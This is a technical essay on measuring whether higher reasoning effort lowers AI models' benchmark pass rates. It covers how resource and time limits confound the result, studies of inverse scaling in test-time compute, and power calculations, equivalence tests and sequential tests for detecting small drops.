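Agents can also run out of computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes running the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations that differed only in available memory and processing power. The strictest gave each task exactly the resources that the benchmark recommends, and the system shut down any environment that exceeded them, even briefly. The loosest had no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than in the strictest configuration (p < 0.01).

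Almost all of the reliable gain appeared above three times the recommended resources. Up to that point, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within noise (p = 0.40), because most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond it, failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many data-science packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory.

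Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over ten attempts at each of 227 problems.

These experiments varied resources, not effort. They are still relevant to effort because an agent that checks its work more may run more tests and install more software, as Sun and colleagues' findings on verification suggest. A memory limit that is harmless at low effort could then lower the score at max effort, though Anthropic did not test this.

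### Why more runs do not remove the shift

An observed drop in pass rate combines the true effect of effort, any penalty the test setup imposes on one effort level, and ordinary run-to-run variation. Averaging over K runs divides the standard error from run-to-run variation by √K but leaves the other two unchanged.

Suppose effort has no effect, but the evaluator runs high effort on machines that lower the pass rate by 6 points. On 89 tasks, if p(1 − p) averages 0.1 at each setting, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points with one run per setting and 0.9 points with 25. The false drop will be significant about a quarter of the time with one run and almost always with 25, so repeating the runs makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

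A fault distorts a comparison much less when it affects both settings equally, which time and token limits do not. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired the defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

### Checks for a limit

1. **Count the stopped runs at each setting.** The count should separate timeouts, token limits, cost caps and crashes. If every stopped run fails, a time or token limit can explain at most as many lost passes as there were stopped runs at the higher setting. Kimi K3, for example, fell from 72 Terminal-Bench tasks at high to 65 at max. If fewer than seven of its max runs timed out, timeouts can't explain the whole drop. This bound doesn't hold for memory, since Anthropic's score rose by more than the number of crashes fell.

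2. **Raise the limit and rerun both settings.** If the gap shrinks by more than noise would allow, the limit caused at least part of it. The evaluator should rerun every task or resume the stopped runs from where they ended. Restarting only the stopped runs gives extra attempts to the setting that had more of them, which inflates its score.

3. **Interleave the settings on the same machines.** Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though it hasn't measured this formally. It recommends running at several times and on several days. Interleaving spreads such disturbances over both settings, but it can't reveal a limit that slower runs reach more often. Only a higher limit can do that.

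Raising one limit may expose another. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, set its resources by Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours. Frontier models rarely or never timed out under these settings, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's maintainers now treat any change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun all trials, so scores before and after such a change aren't comparable.

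Anthropic looks for a range of resources across which scores differ only by noise. This requires enough runs, because with too few, a difference between two configurations as large as the drop under investigation could be statistically non-significant.

### Artefact or part of the task?

One view is that a limit interferes with measuring what a model can do. UK AISI tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets and found that fixed caps systematically understate agents' abilities, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, and newer models benefited most. On this view, an evaluator should raise the limit until raising it further no longer changes the results, and if a drop in pass rate disappears along the way, it was an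 artefact of the limit.

The other view is that finishing in time is part of the work. A programmer who needs a fix within ten minutes gains nothing from an agent that takes twenty. Anthropic takes a middle position on computing resources, saying that tight limits reward efficient strategies, generous limits reward agents that can exploit more resources, and "both are legitimate things to test" if the evaluator states the configuration.

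When a time, token or cost limit causes the drop in pass rate, the drop is good evidence against using high effort under that same limit, but not evidence that more effort makes a model reason worse. A benchmark's limit will seldom match a user's own. Pass rates at several limits, along with the share of runs that finished, would help users choose an effort level for their own limit and help researchers test whether the reasoning itself gets worse.

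Token limits also carry over to other settings better than time or cost limits, because scores under time or cost limits depend partly on the service that runs the model. With the same model, a faster server lets more runs finish within an hour, and a price cut lets more runs finish under a $5 cap like the one Sun and colleagues used.

If a limit is part of the task, it seems fair to tell the model about it. When Carlon and colleagues stated the token limit in Qwen3-14B's prompt, typical reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter, but accuracy at that limit didn't consistently improve. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length of reasoning on GPQA Diamond only from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens. Qwen3-14B is a small model from 2025, and newer ones may plan better around a token limit.

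## Tasks on which longer reasoning gives worse answers

Even when no limit cuts a run short, a model can reason for longer and end with a worse answer. The clearest evidence comes from tasks that researchers built to show this effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models from 2025: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned, so the researchers wrote problems meant to tempt them into mistakes and added existing logic puzzles.

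### How the tasks work

The counting questions are trivial. A prompt begins with a line such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are, and the answer is always 2. One to five distractors separate the two lines, either mathematical statements about topics such as probability or snippets of Python code. There are 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor, 500 for each number of distractors.

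In the regression task, the model predicts a student's grade from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study time has the strongest correlation with the true grade, at 0.73. The score is the typical size of the error, not a pass rate. The third task consists of 200 "zebra puzzles", in which the model uses a list of clues to work out which person has which properties, on grids from 5×5 to 8×8.

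Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they gave Claude and the open-weight models a token budget and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS", or switched thinking off for a budget of zero. They ran OpenAI's models at the built-in low, medium and high effort settings. Each model attempted each question three times at each setting. In the second, they mentioned no budget in the prompt, collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy by rank.

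| Task | Length requested | Answers ranked by length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models fell; o3 and o3-mini stayed near 100%; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B rose | Claude and open-weight models fell, and so did o4-mini |
| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models fell; OpenAI models rose | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 fell; most others changed little |
| Predicting grades | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini got worse |
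| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini rose; most others were noisy | All nine models fell |

As the requested reasoning budget rose, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on questions with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% on those with Python distractors. The fall was steepest when the researchers ranked answers by length. With five mathematical distractors, 70% of R1's shortest answers were correct, compared with 30% of its longest.

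Chance can't explain drops of this size. With 500 questions, the standard error of a drop from nearly 100% to 87% is about 1.6 points, even if we count the three attempts at each question as one. The paper also reports a fall in accuracy only when the change is more than 2 points and the 95% intervals don't overlap. But each set of 2,500 questions follows one template, so the small error bars apply only to questions of that form, not to distracting text in general.

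### The proposed causes

Gema and colleagues read the visible reasoning of Claude and DeepSeek's models to look for possible causes of the worse answers. On the counting questions, the reasoning identified the distractors, turned to the simple answer, then returned to the distractors in an attempt to use all the information in the prompt. Longer reasoning gave more opportunity for this.

OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractors, but had trouble with questions that resemble famous puzzles. One question describes a room in which two people have a 50.7% chance of sharing a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1). Accuracy on such questions rose when the researchers added distractors, most of all for o3. Their explanation is that the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model was less likely to give its memorised solution instead of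 answering the actual question.

On the regression task, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning budget grew. Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades made all the models more accurate and removed the decline for nearly all of them. This makes the decline less worrying for everyday use, because users can often supply examples.

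For the zebra puzzles, Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest answers. The short ones worked through the clues in order, while the long ones tested many hypotheses and repeatedly doubted earlier deductions. They conclude that too much self-doubt lowers accuracy. The table above gives a reason to question this, since requesting more reasoning on the same puzzles helped several models and clearly hurt at most one. (The paper describes R1's result as a pronounced fall in one place and as flat to noisy in another.)

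### Why long answers are often wrong

A model may write a long answer because it has already made a mistake. Suppose it finds the right approach to a puzzle in 80% of attempts, and always reaches the correct answer in 2,000 tokens when it does. In the other 20%, it goes wrong, uses 6,000 tokens and recovers a quarter of the time. All of its short answers are then correct, compared with 25% of its long ones. But stopping every attempt at 2,000 tokens would lower its overall accuracy from 85% to 80%, because the extra reasoning corrects some of the attempts that go wrong.

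Ranking five answers to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes errors, because mistakes can also make answers longer. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the same limitation. For a given question, its longest answers were on average 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones, and on mathematics its shortest were 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate. That is a good reason to prefer the shortest of several finished answers, but it doesn't show that a lower effort setting would have produced better ones. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) adds that longer answers contain more self-revision and attributes their lower accuracy to it, but a model that has made a mistake also has more to revise.

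Comparisons between different questions, such as Hochlehnert and colleagues', are even weaker evidence, because hard questions cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models reasoned longer on questions they got wrong, and attributed this to the questions' difficulty. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) found the relationship between difficulty and reasoning length so consistent across models that it uses the question to predict the length.

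Logic problems of known difficulty show how misleading this can be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, scored problems by their premises, logical operators and number of deductive steps. They compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Complexity | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.6% | 75.5% |
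| Medium | 49.8% | 58.4% |
| High | 38.6% | 39.4% |

With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell by 36 points from the simplest problems to the most complex, where it was not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Complex problems take more steps to solve, so accuracy plotted against answer length would probably fall steeply. But step-by-step reasoning was more accurate than answering directly at every level of complexity.

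Comparing short answers with long ones can even reverse the apparent effect of reasoning. If this model answered the low-complexity problems directly and reasoned through equal numbers of medium- and high-complexity ones, its short answers would be 60.6% correct and its long ones 48.9%, a gap of about 12 points in favour of short answers. Yet reasoning would have improved its score on the harder problems, since without it the model would have got only 44.2% of them right.

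*The Tasteful Agent*, a September 2026 benchmark, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on questions about decision points in long tasks. Both models reasoned longest on the group of questions they got wrong most often. But raising the effort setting from lowest to highest, with everything else kept the same, changed accuracy by only −0.2 points for Sol and +2.2 for Luna. With about 1,000 responses per setting, the standard error of these changes from run noise is at most 2.2 points.

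The remedy is to compare settings chosen by the evaluator, averaging over every attempt at each setting regardless of length. An attempt that goes badly then can't change which setting it is counted under. Gema and colleagues' requested-budget results use this comparison, so the falls on the counting questions are real effects of asking for more reasoning.

### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, also controlled the length of reasoning themselves, but more crudely. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their software replaced it with the word "Wait" so that the model continued. They tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems.

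On the 1,320 school problems of GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. If each problem had one attempt, the standard error of the 17-point fall is 1.6 points at most. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy fell less, from 83.2% with ordinary thinking to 78.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

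Ghosal and colleagues argue that extra thinking lowers accuracy by making a model's answers more varied. They measured this variation with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as forced thinking increased from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

They illustrate the effect with a simple formula. Suppose answers are numbers that follow a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and the reward is another bell curve around the correct answer, with centre μᵣ and spread σᵣ. The expected reward is then

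exp( −(μᵣ − μ)² / (2(σᵣ² + σ²)) ) / √( 2π(σᵣ² + σ²) ).

The numerator grows as σ increases, because more answers reach the correct region. The denominator also grows, because the answers spread over a wider range and fewer fall in any one place. With σᵣ = 1, the expected reward is:

| Spread of answers (σ) | Centre 3 units from the correct answer | Centre on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
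| 3 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.040 |

More spread in a model's answers lowers accuracy if its typical answer is right, but raises accuracy at first and then lowers it if its typical answer is wrong.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer thinking are an illusion, produced by randomness rather than better reasoning. The formula doesn't support that claim well. A model that scores 82% probably has the right typical answer on most problems, and for those the formula predicts an immediate fall, not a gain of 5 points. Answers to mathematics problems also don't lie on a bell curve, since an answer of 41 earns no more credit than 400 when the correct answer is 42.

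The account of the later decline is more convincing. If answers scatter around a correct centre, a majority vote should restore accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues used the same 16,000 tokens for several separate attempts and chose the most common answer. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points over ordinary thinking, while the forced version lowered it by about 12. However, the separate attempts ended naturally, so the experiment doesn't show that a vote would restore accuracy for forced ones.

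### An optimal number of steps

When accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, the pattern is often called an inverted U. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) attributes it to a trade-off in which splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds opportunities for error.

In one study, Qwen2.5 models generated 60 solutions of varied length to each competition mathematics question. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and it was longer for harder questions. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. This gap is probably an overestimate. Each model attempted only 30 questions, and with 60 solutions per question spread across many lengths, there were few at each length, so the length that scored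 best was probably helped by chance. The longest solutions may also include many attempts that had already gone wrong.

Their controlled experiment avoids this last problem. They trained small GPT-2 models to add lists of numbers and used a control token to set how many additions each step should contain. For problems with 24 additions, the results were:

| Steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
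| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

Accumulated errors explain only part of this fall. If steps fail independently, a score of 96% over five steps means each step succeeds 99.2% of the time. At that rate, all 24 steps would succeed 82% of the time, but the model scored only 68%. The smaller steps were therefore less reliable, although each involved less arithmetic. One likely reason is that the model had to copy out the remaining numbers at every step.

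Current reasoning models, unlike these, can go back and correct an error, so extra steps should hurt them less. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts, like Wu and colleagues, that stronger models need fewer steps, but points out that a benchmark such as AIME has no single best reasoning length because its problems vary in difficulty. The same effort setting can therefore be too high for a benchmark's easy tasks and right for its hard ones.

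### From forced reasoning to trained effort

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) cites Ghosal, Gema and others together as consistent evidence of an inverted U, although their experiments differ. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating different ways of using computation as interchangeable, and the warning applies even to a single chain of reasoning. A model may reason for longer because software prevents it from stopping, because the prompt tells it to, because the problem is hard, or because its developer trained it to do so at a higher effort setting. Switching from high to max changes only the last of these.

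Forced continuation is the furthest from normal use, where a model at max effort can still stop when it has finished. The word "Wait" suggests that something is wrong with the current answer, and a model that has already solved the problem can then only keep its correct answer or change it to a wrong one.

Gema and colleagues' prompts have a similar drawback, because they told models to use every token in the budget. A third version of the prompts gave budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and told the models that they didn't need to use them all. The Claude models still became less accurate with larger budgets on the problems with mathematical distractors, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 did so only when there were several distractors. The effect therefore doesn't depend on telling models to use the whole budget or on comparing them with no reasoning at all.

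The OpenAI models are the most direct test of effort because the researchers used those models' own effort settings. Higher effort didn't lower the accuracy of o3 or o3-mini on the mathematical distractors, and it raised the accuracy of all three models on the Python ones. The only clear decline was o3-mini's on predicting grades. In this study, the large falls on the counting questions came from budgets written into a prompt, not from a trained effort setting. The data don't show whether the method or the model family caused the difference, because Claude was tested only with prompts and OpenAI's models only with settings.

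Training doesn't automatically remove the problem. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models with different length penalties, then let each version reason for as long as it chose. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best of the others.

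Nohara and colleagues also counted how often a model's most common answer was correct. This share kept rising as reasoning got longer, even where the pass rate levelled off or fell. Individual attempts also varied more. This supports Ghosal and colleagues' view that such variation causes the decline, but not their view that the gains are an illusion. Someone who takes a single answer may therefore prefer a medium reasoning length, while someone who takes a majority vote may prefer a longer one.

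Some of the scatter may come from answers that were cut off. Training capped answers at 16,000 tokens, so a version that averages more than 12,000 probably reaches the cap on many problems, and an unfinished answer would count as scatter. The versions are also separately trained models rather than settings of one model, and the largest has 4 billion parameters.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models to be brief raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 points, from 40.2% to 66.5%, and lowered small models' accuracy by 3.1 points. Because the researchers assigned the instruction, problem difficulty can't explain the gain. But they measured it on problems where large models do worse than small ones, so it doesn't predict the effect of brevity on an ordinary benchmark.

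### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tasks on models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests of newer models on other tasks, where only the reasoning effort was varied.

On constraint puzzles, which resemble zebra puzzles, more effort helps a lot. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 puzzles at each setting. The model solved 1 puzzle with no reasoning and 81 (27%) at xhigh, even though 35% of the xhigh requests failed before it returned any answer.

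On some tasks, longer reasoning has almost no effect. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) spent 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 without making it more accurate on 85 visual problems, apparently because the model had trouble extracting the right details from the image and more thought didn't help. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked models which meaning of a word a sentence uses. From low to xhigh effort, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92.2% to 91.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 93.7% to 94.6%. If overthinking harms Sonnet 5 on this task, the loss is less than half a point.

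Newer models seem to benefit more from extra reasoning. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, found that Anthropic's 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse didn't improve either, so the trend isn't universal.

Among newer models, the closest match to Gema and colleagues' results is GPT-5.4, whose accuracy on Jiang and Zhai's longest reworded logic problems fell between no reasoning and low effort. At high effort, its accuracy recovered to 65.0%, which is within noise of its score without reasoning. With the original wording, it scored 94.0% at high effort. Inkling's scores on SWE-Bench Pro showed the same drop and recovery. Neither result shows a model that already reasons well getting worse at a higher setting.

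Anyone with access to a current model could test that case with Gema and colleagues' public counting questions. They would use the model's own effort settings, leave out any instruction about token budgets, and compare all the answers at each setting. If the newer Claude models still lost 10 points between high and max effort, 500 questions would be more than enough to show it.

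## How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

A loss of 10 points on 500 questions is easy to detect, but most suspected drops are smaller, and most agent benchmarks have fewer tasks. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 76 to 73 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 3.4 points. With one run per setting, the chance of detecting a true drop of that size was only about 13%. An evaluator can calculate in advance how many runs would give a good chance of detecting it.

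### The sample size for a given drop

Evaluators conventionally aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. Suppose a model attempts each task once at lower effort and once at higher effort. Each pair of attempts scores 1 if only the lower-effort attempt passes, −1 if only the higher-effort attempt passes, and 0 if the results match. The average score is the drop in pass rate, Δ. A pair's score has a variance of ψ − Δ², where ψ is the proportion of pairs with different results (the discordant share). Δ² is usually small enough to ignore, so the average over N independent pairs has a standard error of about √(ψ/N).

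A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed drop of at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed drop falls short of the true one by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true drop must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

Δ = 2.80 √(ψ/N), which gives N = 7.85 ψ / Δ².

GPT-5.6-sol had 13 discordant tasks out of 89 between high and xhigh, so ψ is 14.6%.

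| True drop | Pairs of attempts needed | Runs per setting on 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 115 | 2 |
| 5 points | 459 | 6 |
| 3.4 points | 1,009 | 12 |
| 2 points | 2,866 | 33 |
| 1 point | 11,465 | 129 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many pairs. With one run per setting, only drops of about 11 points or more have at least an 80% chance of being detected.

Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the true effect, according to research by Card and colleagues cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). With one run per setting here, a measured drop must be at least about 8 points to reach significance. If the true drop is 3.4 points, every significant result will overstate it by more than a factor of two.

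### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that effort has the same effect on every task. That can't be exactly true, because a task that always fails at lower effort can't fail more often at higher effort. For a claim about the 89 tasks themselves, the formula slightly overstates the number of runs needed, because unequal effects raise ψ without adding run noise.

Unequal effects across tasks matter a great deal for a claim about similar tasks in general, because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which every rerun gives identical results. If ten runs per setting all produced GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains, the pooled count would be 80 losses and 50 gains. McNemar's test on all the pairs would give a p-value of about 0.01, down from 0.58 for one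 run. The reruns would establish that these 13 tasks respond to effort, but the evidence about other tasks would still be eight losses and five gains.

With 13 discordant tasks out of 89, the true discordant share could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, so detecting a 5-point drop could take from four to nine runs.

The formula also covers only one planned comparison. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tested 78 pairs of configurations, and its strictest threshold was 0.05/78. At that threshold, the 7.85 in the formula becomes 18.1, so each comparison needs 2.3 times as much data. With single runs, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect ranged from 0.115 to 0.266 on its score scale, depending on the pair. It found no significant difference within two groups of configurations, but the gaps there were too small for it to detect reliably.

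### When more runs stop helping

More runs per task reduce the variance from run-to-run noise but not the variance from differences between tasks, Var(pᵢ − qᵢ)/n. Even with unlimited runs, a comparison of n tasks can't reliably detect a general drop smaller than 2.80 τ/√n, where τ is the standard deviation of the effect across tasks. The table applies this to a 5-point drop, with the same discordant share of 14.6%.

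| Standard deviation of the effect across tasks | Runs per setting needed with 89 tasks | Fewest tasks needed with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 8 |
| 10 points | 8 | 32 |
| 15 points | 21 | 71 |
| 20 points | no number is enough | 126 |

An evaluator can estimate τ from a few runs per setting by subtracting the run noise from the spread of the drops across tasks, as Wang does. When the estimate is large, the remaining budget should go to new tasks.

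*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives an example of such a floor. It measured how ARC-AGI-3 scores changed across 27 separate lineages of harnesses that language models had revised. The design could detect an average change as small as about 6.5 points. Unlimited repeats would have lowered this limit only to 5.9 points under one assumption about run noise, but to about 2.1 if the runs were noisier. How much repeats help therefore depends on how much of the observed spread is run noise, which can't be determined from a single run.

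Mustahsan and colleagues found the same limit when estimating a single score. They ran GPT-5 on each of GAIA's 26 hardest questions 64 times, and the 95% interval for its score still extended from 28% to 60%.

With a fixed number of attempts, adding new tasks is always at least as good as repeating tasks for supporting a general claim. In a 400-attempt example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. That example is for a single score, whose variance comes mostly from task difficulty. For a drop between two scores, with τ at 10 points and the same discordant share as before, the same change lowers the standard error by about 43%.

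New tasks cost money too. If creating a task costs c_task and one pair of attempts costs c_pair, the most economical number of runs per setting is

K = √( (run noise / τ²) × (c_task / c_pair) ),

where the run noise is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the mean of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). This adapts a formula that Zhou and colleagues use for a single score. On their LeetCode problems, five runs are about right if a problem costs 100 times as much as one attempt. For the drop in the previous paragraph, the answer is about 37 runs if a task costs 100 times as much as a pair of attempts. Repetition is worth far more when comparing two effort settings than when scoring one, at least while the effect of effort is fairly even across tasks. It also makes sense on benchmarks like FrontierCode, whose tasks are expensive to create.

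### Published run counts

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the most direct guidance. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, they recommend 36 runs per agent to detect a 1-point difference, nine for 2 points and two for 5 points. Their formula is the one above in another form, with run scores in place of pairs of attempts:

runs per setting = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation between runs / Δ)².

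These counts are for SWE-Bench-Verified, which has 500 tasks, and don't apply to smaller benchmarks. On 89 tasks with a discordant share of 14.6%, a score varies between runs by about 2.9 points rather than 1.5, so nine runs per setting would detect a 2-point drop only about 32% of the time.

The smallest numbers in their table are too low for the t-test on run scores that they describe, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. With two runs per setting, the test estimates it from four scores, and its power to detect a 5-point difference is about 45% instead of 80%. With one run per setting, the test is impossible. Using the results for individual tasks avoids this problem, since even two runs on 89 tasks provide plenty of data for estimating the noise.

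Potatmitis and colleagues ran most ReasonBENCH configurations 30 times, and their power analysis gives a minimum of nine runs for detecting high run-to-run variation. They calculated that variation above 2.1 points would make a 5-point difference hard to detect with 90% power, and that nine runs are enough to show that the variation exceeds 2.1 points if it is really 4. With variation of 4 points, detecting the 5-point difference itself takes more runs, about 12 per setting for 80% power and about 15 for 90%.

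Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They chose these numbers because their estimates of the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar attempts at the same task are, stopped changing much at that point. The numbers don't come from power calculations, so a comparison could need far fewer or far more trials. A gain in accuracy many times its standard error is well established whether or not the model has become more consistent, although Mustahsan and colleagues say that gains are trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too.

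### Showing that there is no meaningful drop

To show that higher effort is harmless, an evaluator has to rule out drops as large as the margin, the smallest drop that would matter. A non-significant result alone doesn't do that.

The standard method for showing that two settings are equivalent is two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that higher effort is worse by at least a margin m, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is better by at least m. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the settings count as equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in pass rate lies between −m and m. Someone who only wants to rule out harm needs just the first test.

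If the settings are truly equal, 80% power requires 6.18 ψ/m² pairs to rule out harm and 8.56 ψ/m² to show equivalence in both directions. For GPT-5.6-sol on 89 tasks, ruling out a 5-point drop takes 5 runs per setting, and ruling out a 3-point drop takes 12. If xhigh is truly 1 point worse, ruling out a 3-point drop takes 26 runs per setting instead of 12.

Singh (2026) applies this method in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. None of the 16 claims Singh examined came with a numerical margin stated in advance. In public results for 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models, the typical share of questions whose result changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Of the 145 pairs with identical accuracy, 128 still differed on individual questions. A model's pass rate could likewise be equal at two effort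 settings even if it lost many tasks and gained as many others.

Singh's sample sizes are somewhat too small because Singh uses a multiplier of 6.18 for the two-sided claim, which gives 60% power instead of the stated 80%. For two compressed versions of one model that differed on 17.7% of questions, Singh calculates that 2,730 questions would establish equivalence within 2 points, but the correct figure is about 3,780.

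Small benchmarks can rarely show that two conditions are equivalent within a narrow margin. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 questions but not on a separate set of 77, which it describes as too few. That was right, because the test would have 80% power with 77 questions only if the two conditions differed in correctness on less than half a percent of them, or less than one question. Even 1,037 questions are enough only if the conditions differ on about 5% of them or fewer.

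A statistically significant difference can still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences of at most 4.8 points between the languages for four models, yet all 12 models that scored above the floor passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. That margin may be too wide for comparing effort settings, because many people choosing one would care about a drop of 4.8 points.

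### A drop noticed first needs fresh runs

People usually suspect a drop because they saw one in a chart. If they then test it on the same data, the p-value is too small, because different noise would have led them to test a different drop.

The table of Terminal-Bench results for eight models has 27 steps between neighbouring effort settings. If effort made no difference and each step had an independent error of about 4 points, the largest drop would average about 8 points, close to Kimi K3's 7.9-point fall between high and max. The largest drop in a table is likely to shrink in new runs, and if effort has no effect, it will average zero in those runs.

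The remedy is to treat the original result as the source of the hypothesis and test that hypothesis only on new data. Adding the original runs to the new ones would bring back part of the bias. Correcting for all the comparisons in the chart is an alternative, but it reduces statistical power, and the reader may not know how many other charts would have caught their attention.

Fresh runs on the same tasks are enough to support a claim about that benchmark. A general claim also needs new tasks, because the drop may have stood out partly because of which tasks the benchmark included.

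### Stopping when the result looks significant

Checking the p-value after every run and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance for noise to push the p-value below the threshold. With no true difference, five equally spaced checks raise the rate from 5% to about 14%, ten raise it to about 19%, and checking indefinitely will eventually produce a significant result.

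Some methods do allow a check after every result. One treats the evidence as a bet against the claim that higher effort is no worse:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Pick a task at random from the whole benchmark, allowing repeats, and make one new attempt at each setting.
3. Multiply the score by 1.25 if only lower effort passes and by 0.75 if only higher effort passes. Leave it unchanged if the results match.
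4. Stop and report a drop if the score reaches 20. Otherwise, continue up to a maximum number of pairs chosen in advance.

If higher effort is no worse on average, each step lowers the expected score or leaves it unchanged. Such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses a version of this method, with the same betting fraction of 0.25, to compare language models of different sizes on a fixed set of questions.

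GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains would give a score of 1.25⁸ × 0.75⁵ = 1.4. Even with no gains, it would take 14 losses to reach 20. If the true drop were 5 points, reaching 20 would take about 380 pairs on average, and a limit of about 550 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A one-sided test with a fixed sample needs 361 pairs. The sequential method therefore needs no fewer pairs on average when the drop is the size the evaluator planned for, but it stops much sooner if the drop is larger.

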